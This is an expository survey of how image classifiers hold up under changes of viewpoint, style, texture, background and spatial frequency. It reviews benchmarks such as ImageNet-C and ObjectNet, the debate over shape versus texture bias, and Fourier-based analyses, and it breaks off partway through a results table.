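# Robustness of learned visual features to changes of viewpoint, style and texture

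## Features, invariance and how a shift is measured

A computer vision model is robust if it still recognises things in pictures that differ from the ones it learned from. For example, a person can name a chair in a photograph taken from the front, a pencil sketch, and a photograph taken from underneath. An image classifier, a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, should do the same, but one that has learned only from ordinary photographs often fails on the sketch and the view from below.

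The sketch keeps the chair's outline but loses the colour, wood grain and shadows, while the view from below keeps the colour and grain but replaces the familiar outline with the underside of a seat and the ends of four legs. The label has to stay the same across all three pictures, and so does whatever the classifier bases it on. The classifier can discard the grain, the lighting, the room and the camera position, but it can't discard everything that varies. It needs the backrest to tell a chair from a stool, even though the backrest is easy to miss from below.

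Most image classifiers are neural networks, which turn an image into a label through many steps of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the millions of adjustable numbers used in these steps. Between the pixels and the label, each layer of the network computes features. A feature is a vector (a list) or a map (a grid) of numbers that the network computes from an input and uses for its decision. For example, one map might hold high values wherever the image has a vertical edge. Features are learned rather than picked by hand, and training favours any that help to predict the labels of the training images, even if they would fail on other images. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, give the example of sea turtles and tortoises. People usually photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land,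 so a network can tell them apart by the water. Water is then a cue, meaning image information that can support a decision, but this cue fails when a tortoise is photographed in water.

### Invariance and equivariance

Write x for an image, T for some operation on images (sliding the picture sideways, say) and f for a feature. The feature is invariant to T if

f(Tx) = f(x),

so that the operation leaves it unchanged. It is equivariant if

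f(Tx) = T′f(x),

where T′ is a known operation on the feature. The feature does change here, but predictably. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detector at every position of an image, supply the standard example of both. Slide the chair two pixels to the right and the map of vertical edges slides two pixels to the right as well (borders aside), which is equivariance. Add up all the values in the map and the total stays put, which is invariance.

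The better property depends on the task. A label should be invariant to the chair's position, but a robot that has to pick the chair up needs its position and orientation. Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a feature that equals 7 for every image is invariant to every change, but such a feature is useless. A good feature has to ignore the change and still separate the classes.

The formulas describe sliding or brightening an image very well, but they fit the changes of viewpoint and style in the kitchen chair example less well. No operation on the front photograph can produce the view from below, because the photograph doesn't show the underside of the seat, and no single T turns a photograph into the sketch a particular person would have drawn. For changes like these, researchers mostly collect test images instead of specifying T.

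### Domains and shifts

A domain is a body of data with a common look or source, such as photographs, sketches or one microscope's images. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) formally defines a domain as a probability distribution over inputs together with a function that assigns each input its label. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Formally, the joint distribution P(X, Y) of images X and labels Y differs between training and test time.

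In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues single out covariate shift, the case that matters most here. Under covariate shift, the images change but the probability of a label given an image, P(Y | X), does not. For example, a chair is still labelled a chair when it is sketched instead of photographed. They add that most robustness test sets for ImageNet models involve covariate shift. ImageNet is the large collection of labelled photos that the field uses to train and compare models. Its usual version has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images.

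Preparing for a shift is harder when no data from the new domain is available. In *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) describe domain generalization as learning a model from several domains that must then work on an unseen one. The learner gets no examples from the new domain, not even unlabelled ones, whereas in domain adaptation it gets some.

### What the test sets change

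ImageNet-C comes closest to isolating a single factor. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) algorithmically corrupted the ImageNet validation photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities. Every corrupted image has a clean original, so almost all of the extra error comes from the chosen corruption. They saved the files as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with added noise also has a little compression. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 32-by-32-pixel images in 10 and 100 classes.

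ImageNet-R changes how objects are depicted. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photos, whereas Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gathered 30,000 paintings, cartoons, embroideries, tattoos, toys, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs from those classes and 63.9% of the renditions. That gap combines the effects of many differences, since an origami elephant differs from a photographed one in texture, colour, proportions, pose and background. There is also no photograph of the same elephant to compare it with. As is usual, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) instead uses ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes as the clean baseline and restricts the model's answers to those classes.

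ImageNet-Sketch covers more classes in fewer styles. Wang and colleagues searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names, limited the results to black-and-white images, and cleaned them by hand. They kept 50 images per class, adding flipped and rotated copies where fewer than 50 remained. The drawings have no colour and little texture, but they are also new images of new objects, so shape and composition vary too. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the modern use of neural networks in vision, classified 12.0% of them correctly.

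*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) varies how objects are photographed rather than their style. The team paid crowd workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, with the kind of room (one of four), camera viewpoint (one of three) and object rotation (one of 50) chosen at random. The dataset contains 50,000 photographs of 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. On those 113, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, while people in a preliminary test recognised about 95% of the objects.

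Each ObjectNet image combines a background, a rotation and a viewpoint, and is labelled for all three, so one can sort the results by each factor afterwards. Barbu and colleagues did this for one network and found gaps between the best and worst settings of about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. These figures are probably too high, because they ranked the settings within each class before averaging over classes. With about 160 images per class, spread over as many as 50 rotations, some settings will rank highest by luck. The controls are also incomplete, since the workers could not rotate every object equally easily and some classes tend to have particular colours.

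PACS and DomainNet are image datasets grouped by domain. Li and colleagues built PACS from 9,991 images of seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person) in four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. The usual experiment trains on three domains and tests on the fourth. DomainNet, by Peng and colleagues, has about 0.6 million images of 345 classes in six domains: clipart, infographics, paintings, photographs, sketches and the quick doodles that players of an online drawing game made. In both datasets, a change of domain can alter several factors at once. The PACS images come from four sources, so moving from photo to sketch changes the style and usually the source too.

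Hendrycks and colleagues argue that mixing several factors in unspecified ways has made it hard to settle why models fail. They built two datasets to separate the factors. StreetView StoreFronts contains pictures of shops, and each of its test sets changes only the year, the country or the camera. DeepFashion Remixed does the same for the size, occlusion, viewpoint and zoom of clothes. Djolonga and colleagues made a synthetic dataset, SI-Score, that varies object size, location and rotation. Even a single factor can involve several changes, however. In StreetView StoreFronts, error rates roughly doubled on French shops, which differed in architecture, shop design and presumably much else.

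Another drawback of exact control is that the images may not resemble any that a model will be used on. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) separates synthetic shifts, made by modifying existing images, from natural ones, where the images are unmodified. Across 204 ImageNet models, robustness to synthetic shifts was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this depends on the shift. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that results on artificial blur tracked results on real blur. The two findings are compatible, since training on artificial blur may well help a model handle real blur without helping it recognize a chair seen from below.

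### Effective robustness

Accuracy under shift is a poor measure of robustness by itself, because a model that is more accurate overall will also be more accurate under shift. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, error on clean ImageNet photographs fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and average error on ImageNet-C, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, fell to 76.7. But when Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the errors that the corruptions added, they found a negligible change from AlexNet to the ResNet family.

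Taori and colleagues deal with this by drawing a trend line. They plotted 78 ordinary ImageNet models, with accuracy on the standard test along one axis and accuracy under shift along the other, both on a stretched percentage scale, and the points fell close to a straight line. The line gives a prediction β for any standard accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is what it achieves beyond that prediction:

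ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ accuracy under shift. Suppose a model gets 75% on ordinary photographs, and models with 75% typically get 50% on sketches. If this one gets 58%, its effective robustness is 8 points. If it gets 50%, its effective robustness is zero, however respectable 50% may be.

Eight points would be a large value on some shifts. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure, the notable outliers among the more accurate models in 2020 had values of 1.1 to 2.1 points.

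A training method can also raise ρ while making a model less accurate under shift. This happens when the method lowers accuracy everywhere, but lowers it less under shift than the trend predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift when the method is added to a given model. Adversarial training, which trains a network against tiny worst-case changes to the pixels, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test of neighbouring video frames. Its average relative robustness there, for ResNet-50 models, was −8.5 points, which means that on average these models made more errors on the test than they did without adversarial training.

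A more fundamental problem is that the line comes from models trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet as the standard test. CLIP, a family of models that learn from web images and their captions, can classify ImageNet photographs without having trained on ImageNet's labels, and by the usual measure it has exceptional effective robustness. But ImageNet favours the models that were trained on it, so CLIP's score there may understate its general ability and make its predicted accuracy under shift too low. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) replaces the single standard test with several, and the advantage of CLIP models then disappears. Comparisons of effective robustness are therefore safest between models with the same training data.

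A single number also doesn't show which changes a model is robust to. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) computes effective robustness for each factor in ImageNet-X, whose images are labelled with what is unusual about them. CLIP models did better than other ImageNet models on six of ten factors, including colour, shape and texture, but worse on pose and partly visible objects.

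### The Fourier transform

Scores like these measure how much a model loses. Describing what changed in the image needs another tool, and much of the work on style and texture uses the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves. Four numbers are enough to show how it works. Take one short row of pixels with brightness (5, 5, 1, 1), a step from light to dark. The transform turns the four samples x₀ to x₃ into four coefficients,

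Xₖ = x₀ + x₁(−i)ᵏ + x₂(−1)ᵏ + x₃(i)ᵏ, for k = 0, 1, 2, 3,

where i is the square root of −1. The coefficients come out as 12, 4 − 4i, 0 and 4 + 4i. Each has an amplitude, its length as an arrow in the plane of complex numbers, which gives the strength of a wave, and a phase, the angle of the arrow, which gives the wave's position. The amplitudes are 12, 5.66, 0 and 5.66.

The first coefficient, 12, is the sum of the four samples, or four times their average brightness. The second describes a wave that completes one cycle across the row. The third describes the fastest wave that four samples can represent, which alternates between high and low at every sample, and it is zero because the row contains none of that wave. The fourth mirrors the second because the samples are real numbers. Spatial frequency is how quickly a wave varies across the image, from low for broad gradients to high for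 fine detail.

If the step moves by one sample and the value that drops off the end returns at the front, the row becomes (1, 5, 5, 1) and the coefficients become 12, −4 − 4i, 0 and −4 + 4i. The amplitudes stay the same, but the phases of the second and fourth coefficients each change by a quarter turn. Amplitude is therefore invariant to this kind of shift, and phase is equivariant to it. Real photographs don't wrap around, so for them the invariance is only approximate. Because the amplitudes are the same before and after the shift, the step can't be located from them alone.

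Brightening every sample of the original row by 2 instead gives (7, 7, 3, 3) and changes only the first coefficient, from 12 to 20. A uniform change in brightness alters one amplitude without moving anything in the image, which suggests why some remedies exchange amplitudes between images and keep the phases.

A filter weakens some frequencies and keeps others. Adding a fine ripple of +1, −1, +1, −1 to the original row gives (6, 4, 2, 0), which raises the third coefficient from 0 to 4 and leaves the rest unchanged. A low-pass filter keeps the slow variation by deleting the third coefficient, and transforming back restores the clean step (5, 5, 1, 1). A high-pass filter keeps the fast variation by deleting every coefficient except the third, which leaves only the ripple. If the low-pass filter is so strict that it keeps only the first coefficient, the row becomes (3, 3, 3, 3) and the step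 is lost along with the ripple.

Images and the feature maps inside a network can be decomposed the same way, into waves that run in every direction. A signal can also be filtered without the transform. Replacing each sample of (6, 4, 2, 0) with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour, wrapping around at the end, gives (5, 3, 1, 3). The ripple's coefficient is back to zero, but the amplitude of the slow wave has also dropped, from 5.66 to 4. Blurring a photograph is this kind of averaging in two dimensions. It is a low-pass filter that removes fine texture but also softens the edges of the chair.

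## Texture, shape and colour as cues for recognising objects

An ordinary photograph of an elephant shows its outline, its wrinkled grey skin and often the savannah around it. A classifier could identify the elephant from any of these cues, so its accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't show which one it uses. To find out, researchers either build images in which the cues indicate different objects, or remove one cue and measure how much accuracy drops. The two approaches have led to different conclusions about the same network.

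### The cue-conflict experiment

BagNets are networks that classify an image using only small patches of it, ignoring how the patches are arranged. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet's validation photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. Results like this fit poorly with the view, common until about 2018, that convolutional networks assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

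In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the common view by setting shape against texture. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories (such as bear, bottle, car and chair), and 48 texture images, three per category. Animal textures were typically patches of skin or fur. Bottles have no characteristic surface, so their textures were photographs of many bottles side by side. They kept only images that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

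They then combined pairs of images by style transfer. This method adjusts the pixels of a new image until its features in a network match those of the object photograph in layout and those of the texture image in overall statistics, meaning which features tend to occur together, regardless of position. One of the resulting images showed a cat covered in elephant skin. ResNet-50 gave it a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

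Sixteen shapes and 16 textures make 256 combinations. With five images for each, the set has 1,280 images. Eighty of them pair a category with itself (a bicycle with bicycle texture), which leaves 1,200 true cue-conflict images. The score is

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

where n_shape counts the answers that match the shape and n_texture those that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out. If a network follows the shape on 20 images, the texture on 60 and neither on another 20, its shape bias is 25%.

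Ten people saw the same images, each for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to cut processing short. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The team told them there was no right or wrong answer. People's shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The team told another ten people to ignore the shape and pick the texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias.

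Simpler tests had suggested the same thing. The networks recognised greyscale photographs about as well as colour ones, but did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on line drawings. However, silhouettes and drawings look unlike the images in ImageNet, so the networks may have done poorly because the images were unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues designed the cue-conflict images to avoid this problem by keeping the statistics of natural images.

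### Doubts about the images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the images favour texture because style transfer covered the white background as well as the object. A network that pools evidence across the whole image therefore receives far more texture than shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports this objection by showing that masking the texture outside the object raised networks' shape bias, although the shape had not changed. The rise was about as large as that from training on stylised images.

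Geirhos and colleagues had already found a hint of this in a control experiment. When they filled silhouettes with texture and left the surroundings white, the networks' texture bias was weaker. They gave this result less weight because the filled silhouettes don't separate shape from texture as clearly.

The textures also contain other cues. Elephant skin is grey, and a chair texture contains recognisable pieces of chairs, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to the shape of a chair leg. Burgert and colleagues also suspect that the human scores are too high, because the icons people clicked were silhouettes and may have biased them towards shape. Their own study used written category names instead, but it didn't include cue-conflict images, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

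Even perfect cue-conflict images would measure only which cue a network follows when two cues disagree. As *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out, this may differ from how much the network depends on each cue in ordinary photographs, where the cues agree. A network's middle layers can also contain shape information that does not determine its final answer.

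### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues took 800 ordinary photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories, and suppressed one cue at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. A 3-by-3 grid suppresses what they call global shape. Its pieces are about 75 pixels wide, so one piece can hold a dog's whole head, but the dog's outline is lost. A 6-by-6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, cuts up the head as well, which suppresses local shape.

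To suppress texture, the team used a bilateral filter, a blur that gives less weight to neighbouring pixels whose colour is very different. Take a row of pixels with brightness 100, 110, 100, 200, 210, 200, which has a fine ripple on both sides of a strong edge. Suppose the filter averages each pixel with its immediate neighbours and leaves out any that differ by more than 50. The row becomes roughly 105, 103, 105, 205, 203, 205. The ripple has shrunk from 10 to 2, but the edge is still 100 high. Including every immediate neighbour in the average would have reduced the edge to 33. To suppress colour, the team converted the photographs to greyscale.

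Twenty people and a range of networks classified the resulting images. The table shows the accuracy each kept, as a percentage of accuracy on the untouched photographs.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
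| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape, whereas a network that relied mainly on texture should have lost most of its accuracy without it. A modern training recipe, with longer training and heavier augmentation, more than doubled the accuracy that the same architecture kept without local shape. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, did slightly better, and CLIP nearly matched people. Not all newer designs improved, however, as EfficientNet kept 24% without local shape and MobileNetV3 kept 22%.

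The comparison between 80% and 28% is weaker than it looks because the two treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left about half of the fine variation in place (55% of the local variance and 49% of the high-frequency energy), whereas shuffling on the 6-by-6 grid reduced the similarity of the edges to about 20% of its original value. They acknowledge that their filters reduce cues without eliminating them.

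They also acknowledge that shuffling adds straight edges between the squares. To test the effect of these edges, they drew them onto unshuffled photographs. On an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the edges alone and 7% with full shuffling. The edges therefore don't explain the whole loss, although they reduced the network's accuracy by nearly half. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% with the edges and 35% with shuffling, so some of its advantage on shuffled images may come from tolerating grid lines better. Modern training recipes often erase rectangles from images or paste in patches from other images, which would teach a network to tolerate such lines.

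The choice of photographs also matters, because most of the 800 were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and such images probably contain more cues than the model needs. When the team extended the analysis to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average retained accuracy was 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture mattered more there than in the 16-category test, although 88% of classes still depended more on local shape than on texture. Classes that depended unusually little on local shape included zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall, which all have distinctive patterns.

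Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, also removed one cue at a time and got almost the opposite result. They suppressed texture with 16,384 steps of edge-enhancing diffusion, which spreads colour along edges but hardly across them. To suppress shape, they divided the image into polygons by assigning each pixel to the nearest of 32 random points, then filled each polygon with a random piece of the same image. ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, correctly classified 98.9% of the original images, 84.8% with the shape scrambled, and only 32.6% with the texture removed.

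The two studies used different images and slightly different networks, but the reversal more likely comes from how they altered the images. Thousands of diffusion steps probably remove far more texture than one pass of a bilateral filter. Random pieces can also repeat an informative part of the object several times, whereas shuffled squares show each part once. There is no common unit for comparing amounts of texture and shape. Heinert and colleagues partly avoid this problem by dividing each network's two accuracies by the averages over all the networks they tested. The resulting score shows whether a network relies on shape more than the average network does, and by this measure ResNet-101 relies more on texture. Comparing networks on the same altered images is generally safer than comparing cues.

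### REFINED-BIAS

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each of the original cue-conflict images. They correctly named 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures. Agreement between raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. In some images the texture hides the object, such as a keyboard that can't be seen under elephant skin.

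This casts some doubt on the results for both networks and people in the original comparison. A network can't classify an image by a shape that is no longer visible. People won't choose a texture they can't recognise, so unrecognisable textures may account for part of their 95.9% shape bias. That could also help to explain why people kept picking the shape when they were trying to pick the texture.

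The ratio also doesn't measure how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. Suppose one network identifies the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2%, while another identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Since 8/(8 + 2) and 80/(80 + 20) both equal 0.8, the two networks have the same shape bias, although the first identifies one of the cues in only 10% of the images and the second does so in all of them. Low rates occur in practice. Across the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested, the top answer among all classes matched the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, so three quarters of the answers matched neither.

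The replacement dataset, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images that each show a single cue. The shape images come from ten classes with a distinctive form, such as clock and hourglass. A program isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. The texture images come from ten classes with a distinctive surface, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral, and consist of rearranged patches from inside the object. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, with kappas of 0.98 and 0.80.

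The score uses the network's ranking of all its classes instead of only its top answer. If the correct class for image i comes in place rᵢ, then over N images

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ.

If the correct class ranks first, second and hundredth for three images, the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3 ≈ 0.50. Accuracy would be 0.33, because it counts second and hundredth place equally as errors. The team computes shape sensitivity and texture sensitivity separately, then calculates a preference from their ratio.

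A ResNet-50 with standard training scored 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, which is almost no preference, whereas its shape bias on the cue-conflict images was 22%. The BagNet with 9-by-9 patches scored 0.052 for shape and 0.719 for texture. Its low shape score is reassuring, because a network that can't relate distant parts of an image should fail on outlines. Swin-B, a transformer (a network that relates patches of an image to one another by learned weights), scored high on both, with 0.805 for shape and 0.751 for texture.

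The shape-bias ratio can be misleading because it can rise even when a network becomes less sensitive to shape. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained against large pixel changes had a cue-conflict shape bias of 74%, more than three times that of the standard network, but its shape sensitivity (0.429) and texture sensitivity (0.503) were both lower than the standard network's. One of the modern training recipes raised shape sensitivity to 0.853 and texture sensitivity to 0.678, but lowered cue-conflict shape bias to 20%.

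REFINED-BIAS has weaknesses too. Its comparison of human scores was uneven, because people saw one cue at a time in the new images but had to find two in each of the old ones. Since the shape and texture images come from different classes, the preference score compares, for example, the outline of an hourglass with the surface of a strawberry. It can't show which cue a network would follow for a cat, where both are informative. On classes without one distinctive cue, the score no longer showed a significant effect for any of four kinds of training that should increase shape preference. The shape images are also white contours on black, the kind of unfamiliar image that the cue-conflict design was meant to avoid, although convolutional networks still recognised 46% of them on average, compared with 63% of the texture images.

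Kim and colleagues defend their benchmark mainly on the grounds that it measures a stronger shape preference in networks whose training should produce one. By this standard, Burgert and colleagues' test failed, because it showed no shift, or a shift towards texture, even after training on images with altered textures. But the standard is valid only if the training works as intended. If it doesn't, a sound test should show no shift either. Kim and colleagues also concede that their outlines may miss three-dimensional form and that their texture patches may keep traces of shape.

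### How much of the texture-bias claim survives

On cue-conflict images, standard convolutional networks choose the texture far more often than people do. Later teams have confirmed this with the same images, finding similar shape biases, including 22% for ResNet-50 and 18% for ResNet-101. These results don't show that the networks can't use shape, or that convolution makes them prefer texture. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the preference to ImageNet, not convolution, and raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% by training it on photographs restyled as paintings. Burgert and colleagues reject the claim that the bias is "inherent", but that claim is stronger than the one Geirhos and colleagues made in 2018.

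Part of the remaining dispute is over what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as any region whose statistics are the same throughout, and it may contain small shapes, such as the bottles in a crowd of bottles. Burgert and colleagues reserve the word for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the contours of an object's parts as local shape. A network that recognises chairs by their legs could be described as biased towards texture under the first definition and reliant on local shape under the second.

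The strongest evidence is that older convolutional networks depend more than people do on small-scale structure and less on how the parts fit together. BagNets show that small patches are enough to classify many ImageNet images. When nine large pieces of an image were rearranged, the standard ResNet-50 lost 17% of its accuracy and people lost about 4%. With 36 small pieces, the losses were 72% and about 24%. It is still unclear whether surface texture or the contours of parts matter more within those small pieces, because the suppression studies disagree sharply. The gap between networks and people is also much smaller with newer training recipes, so the figures from 2018 are a poor guide to current networks.

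### Models that learn from images and text

CLIP came closest to people in the suppression test, which Burgert and colleagues attribute to learning from captions. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) provides similar evidence for the effect of language. On cue-conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, standard networks mostly followed texture, while networks also guided by language during training relied markedly more on shape. The doubts about cue-conflict images apply to this result too.

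Training with language may be only part of the reason for CLIP's shape preference. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, and the version tested is a transformer, so it differs from ResNet-50 in training data and architecture as well as in its use of captions. Kim and colleagues found a significant shape preference in all three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and in DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. The old cue-conflict images gave a significant result for only one of the three OpenCLIP models.

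Newer vision-language models answer questions about an image in words, so what the image shows may also conflict with what the text suggests. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested this with objects in colours they don't normally have. On clear images, the models reported the colour shown 64 to 79% of the time.

The same study gave models two slightly different values for one quantity, one shown on a ruler in an image and the other stated in text. An ideal observer weights each cue in proportion to its reliability, which is one divided by the variance when errors are normally distributed. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 for the ruler readings and 0.05 for the text, the image should get a weight of 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2. Across the models, the ideal weight on the image ranged from 0.15 to 0.54, and the actual weight from 0.01 to 0.49. Two Qwen models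 adjusted their weights almost exactly as the ideal observer would, while the two models that read the ruler least accurately gave the image much less weight than was ideal even for their accuracy. The experiments compared images with text, so they don't show whether such models rely on shape or on texture.

### Medical and satellite images

Most of these tests use photographs of everyday objects, for which shape is usually a good cue. To see whether the pattern holds for other kinds of images, Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on five medical datasets and five sets of satellite and aerial images, and suppressed the same cues. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 is the accuracy of guessing and 1 is the accuracy on untouched images.

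Removing colour from the medical images severely reduced performance on most datasets, but not on a set of chest X-rays, which have no colour. Smoothing away texture reduced performance moderately for tissue slides and blood cells but made little difference for retinas and skin lesions. Shape mattered less than in everyday photographs. These results are plausible because doctors also use colour to judge skin lesions and stained tissue. Making a network rely more on shape could therefore remove evidence it needs.

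Removing texture from satellite and aerial images substantially reduced accuracy on all five datasets, and removing colour also reduced it. A field or a residential area has no characteristic outline and is recognisable from above largely by its pattern. Networks first trained on ImageNet still relied on some of the cues they had learned there. Compared with networks without this pretraining, their accuracy fell by up to 7% more when shape was removed, and by up to 20% less when texture or colour was removed.

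These results show which cues the networks use, but networks don't always use the cues they should. A network that needs colour to classify tissue may have learned something about disease or only one laboratory's stain, and distinguishing these would require images from another laboratory. Some of the medical networks also had low accuracy even before any cues were suppressed. The retina network classified 57.5% of the unaltered images correctly, so the share of its accuracy that remains after suppression is less informative.

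### Scene background

The background is also a cue, such as the water around sea turtles. To measure its influence, researchers cut objects out of photographs and paste them onto other backgrounds. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) describes a design by Xiao and colleagues in which each object gets a new background from either its own class or a random class. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so a difference in accuracy between them should come mainly from the background's content. *ForAug* (2025), a method for making training images, adds a milder condition in which software fills the hole left by the object before the object is pasted back onto its original background.

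How much a classifier relies on the background depends partly on how it chooses a label. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compared a baseline classifier with one built from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. A diffusion classifier adds noise to the image, has the model remove it once for each candidate label, and picks the label that gives the smallest error. With the background removed, the baseline scored 97.14%, about the same as on the untouched images. The diffusion classifier scored 81.30%, below its normal accuracy.

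The likely reason is that the diffusion classifier adds up its errors over every pixel, so when an object fills a fifth of the picture, the other four fifths of the pixels in the sum are scenery. Whenever a background was present, it accounted for more of the error than the object did at every stage of the noise removal. The baseline's result shows only that the classifier could recognise objects without a background, and a background that suggests the wrong class could still mislead it.

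## Coarse and fine detail: which spatial frequencies models depend on

Shape, texture and colour describe what a person sees in a photograph, while spatial frequency divides the image more mechanically. Frequencies are easier to manipulate than these cues because a filter can delete one band and leave the others untouched, but the results are harder to interpret in terms of shape or texture.

### Filtering images and adding waves

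The simplest test is to filter some spatial frequencies out of the images. If researchers filter only the test images, the drop in accuracy shows how much a trained network depends on the frequencies they removed, although some of the drop may come from the images being unfamiliar. If they filter the training images too, the accuracy shows how much useful information the remaining frequencies contain, whether or not a network trained on unfiltered images would use it.

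In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested ImageNet networks on images with either the high or the low spatial frequencies removed. The networks classified over 30% of images correctly after low-pass filtering so severe that the images looked like blobs of colour. Accuracy was about 50% after severe high-pass filtering, which left patterns that people can hardly see. Both ends of the frequency spectrum therefore contain information about the class.

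The other approach is to add a disturbance at one frequency and count the errors. The Fourier heat map, which Yin and colleagues used for this, covers every frequency in turn. Let U be a single wave, scaled so that the squares of its pixel values sum to 1. The altered image is

X̃ = X + r·v·U,

where v sets the strength of the wave and r is +1 or −1 at random. In the four-pixel row (5, 5, 1, 1), the fastest wave is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). With v = 2, the row becomes either (6, 4, 2, 0) or (4, 6, 0, 2).

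The colour of each cell in the map shows the network's error rate on many images altered by the same wave. Cells near the centre represent slow waves and cells near the border represent fast ones, while a cell's direction from the centre gives the direction in which the wave runs. Every wave has the same strength, so the cells are comparable. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used a strength of v = 4, which changes a typical pixel in a 32 × 32 image by about 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small blue spot (few errors) at the centre of a red field (many errors) means that the network tolerates only the slowest waves.

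The map shows which added patterns disrupt a network, which may differ from the patterns it uses to recognise objects. Each test also adds only one wave, whereas real corruptions combine many. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measure sensitivity without adding waves, by computing how strongly the network responds to a tiny change in each pixel and taking the Fourier transform of those responses. The frequencies that mattered most depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture, so a finding about one network may not hold for another.

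### What noise and adversarial training change

Earlier work had found that adding random noise to training images made networks more robust to noise and to many kinds of blur, but less robust to fog and low contrast. Adversarial training had the same side effect, and Yin and colleagues wanted to explain why. The table gives the networks' accuracies on CIFAR-10-C in percent, averaged over the five severity levels. The last column is for a network trained and tested with a low-pass filter in front of it.

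| | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 |
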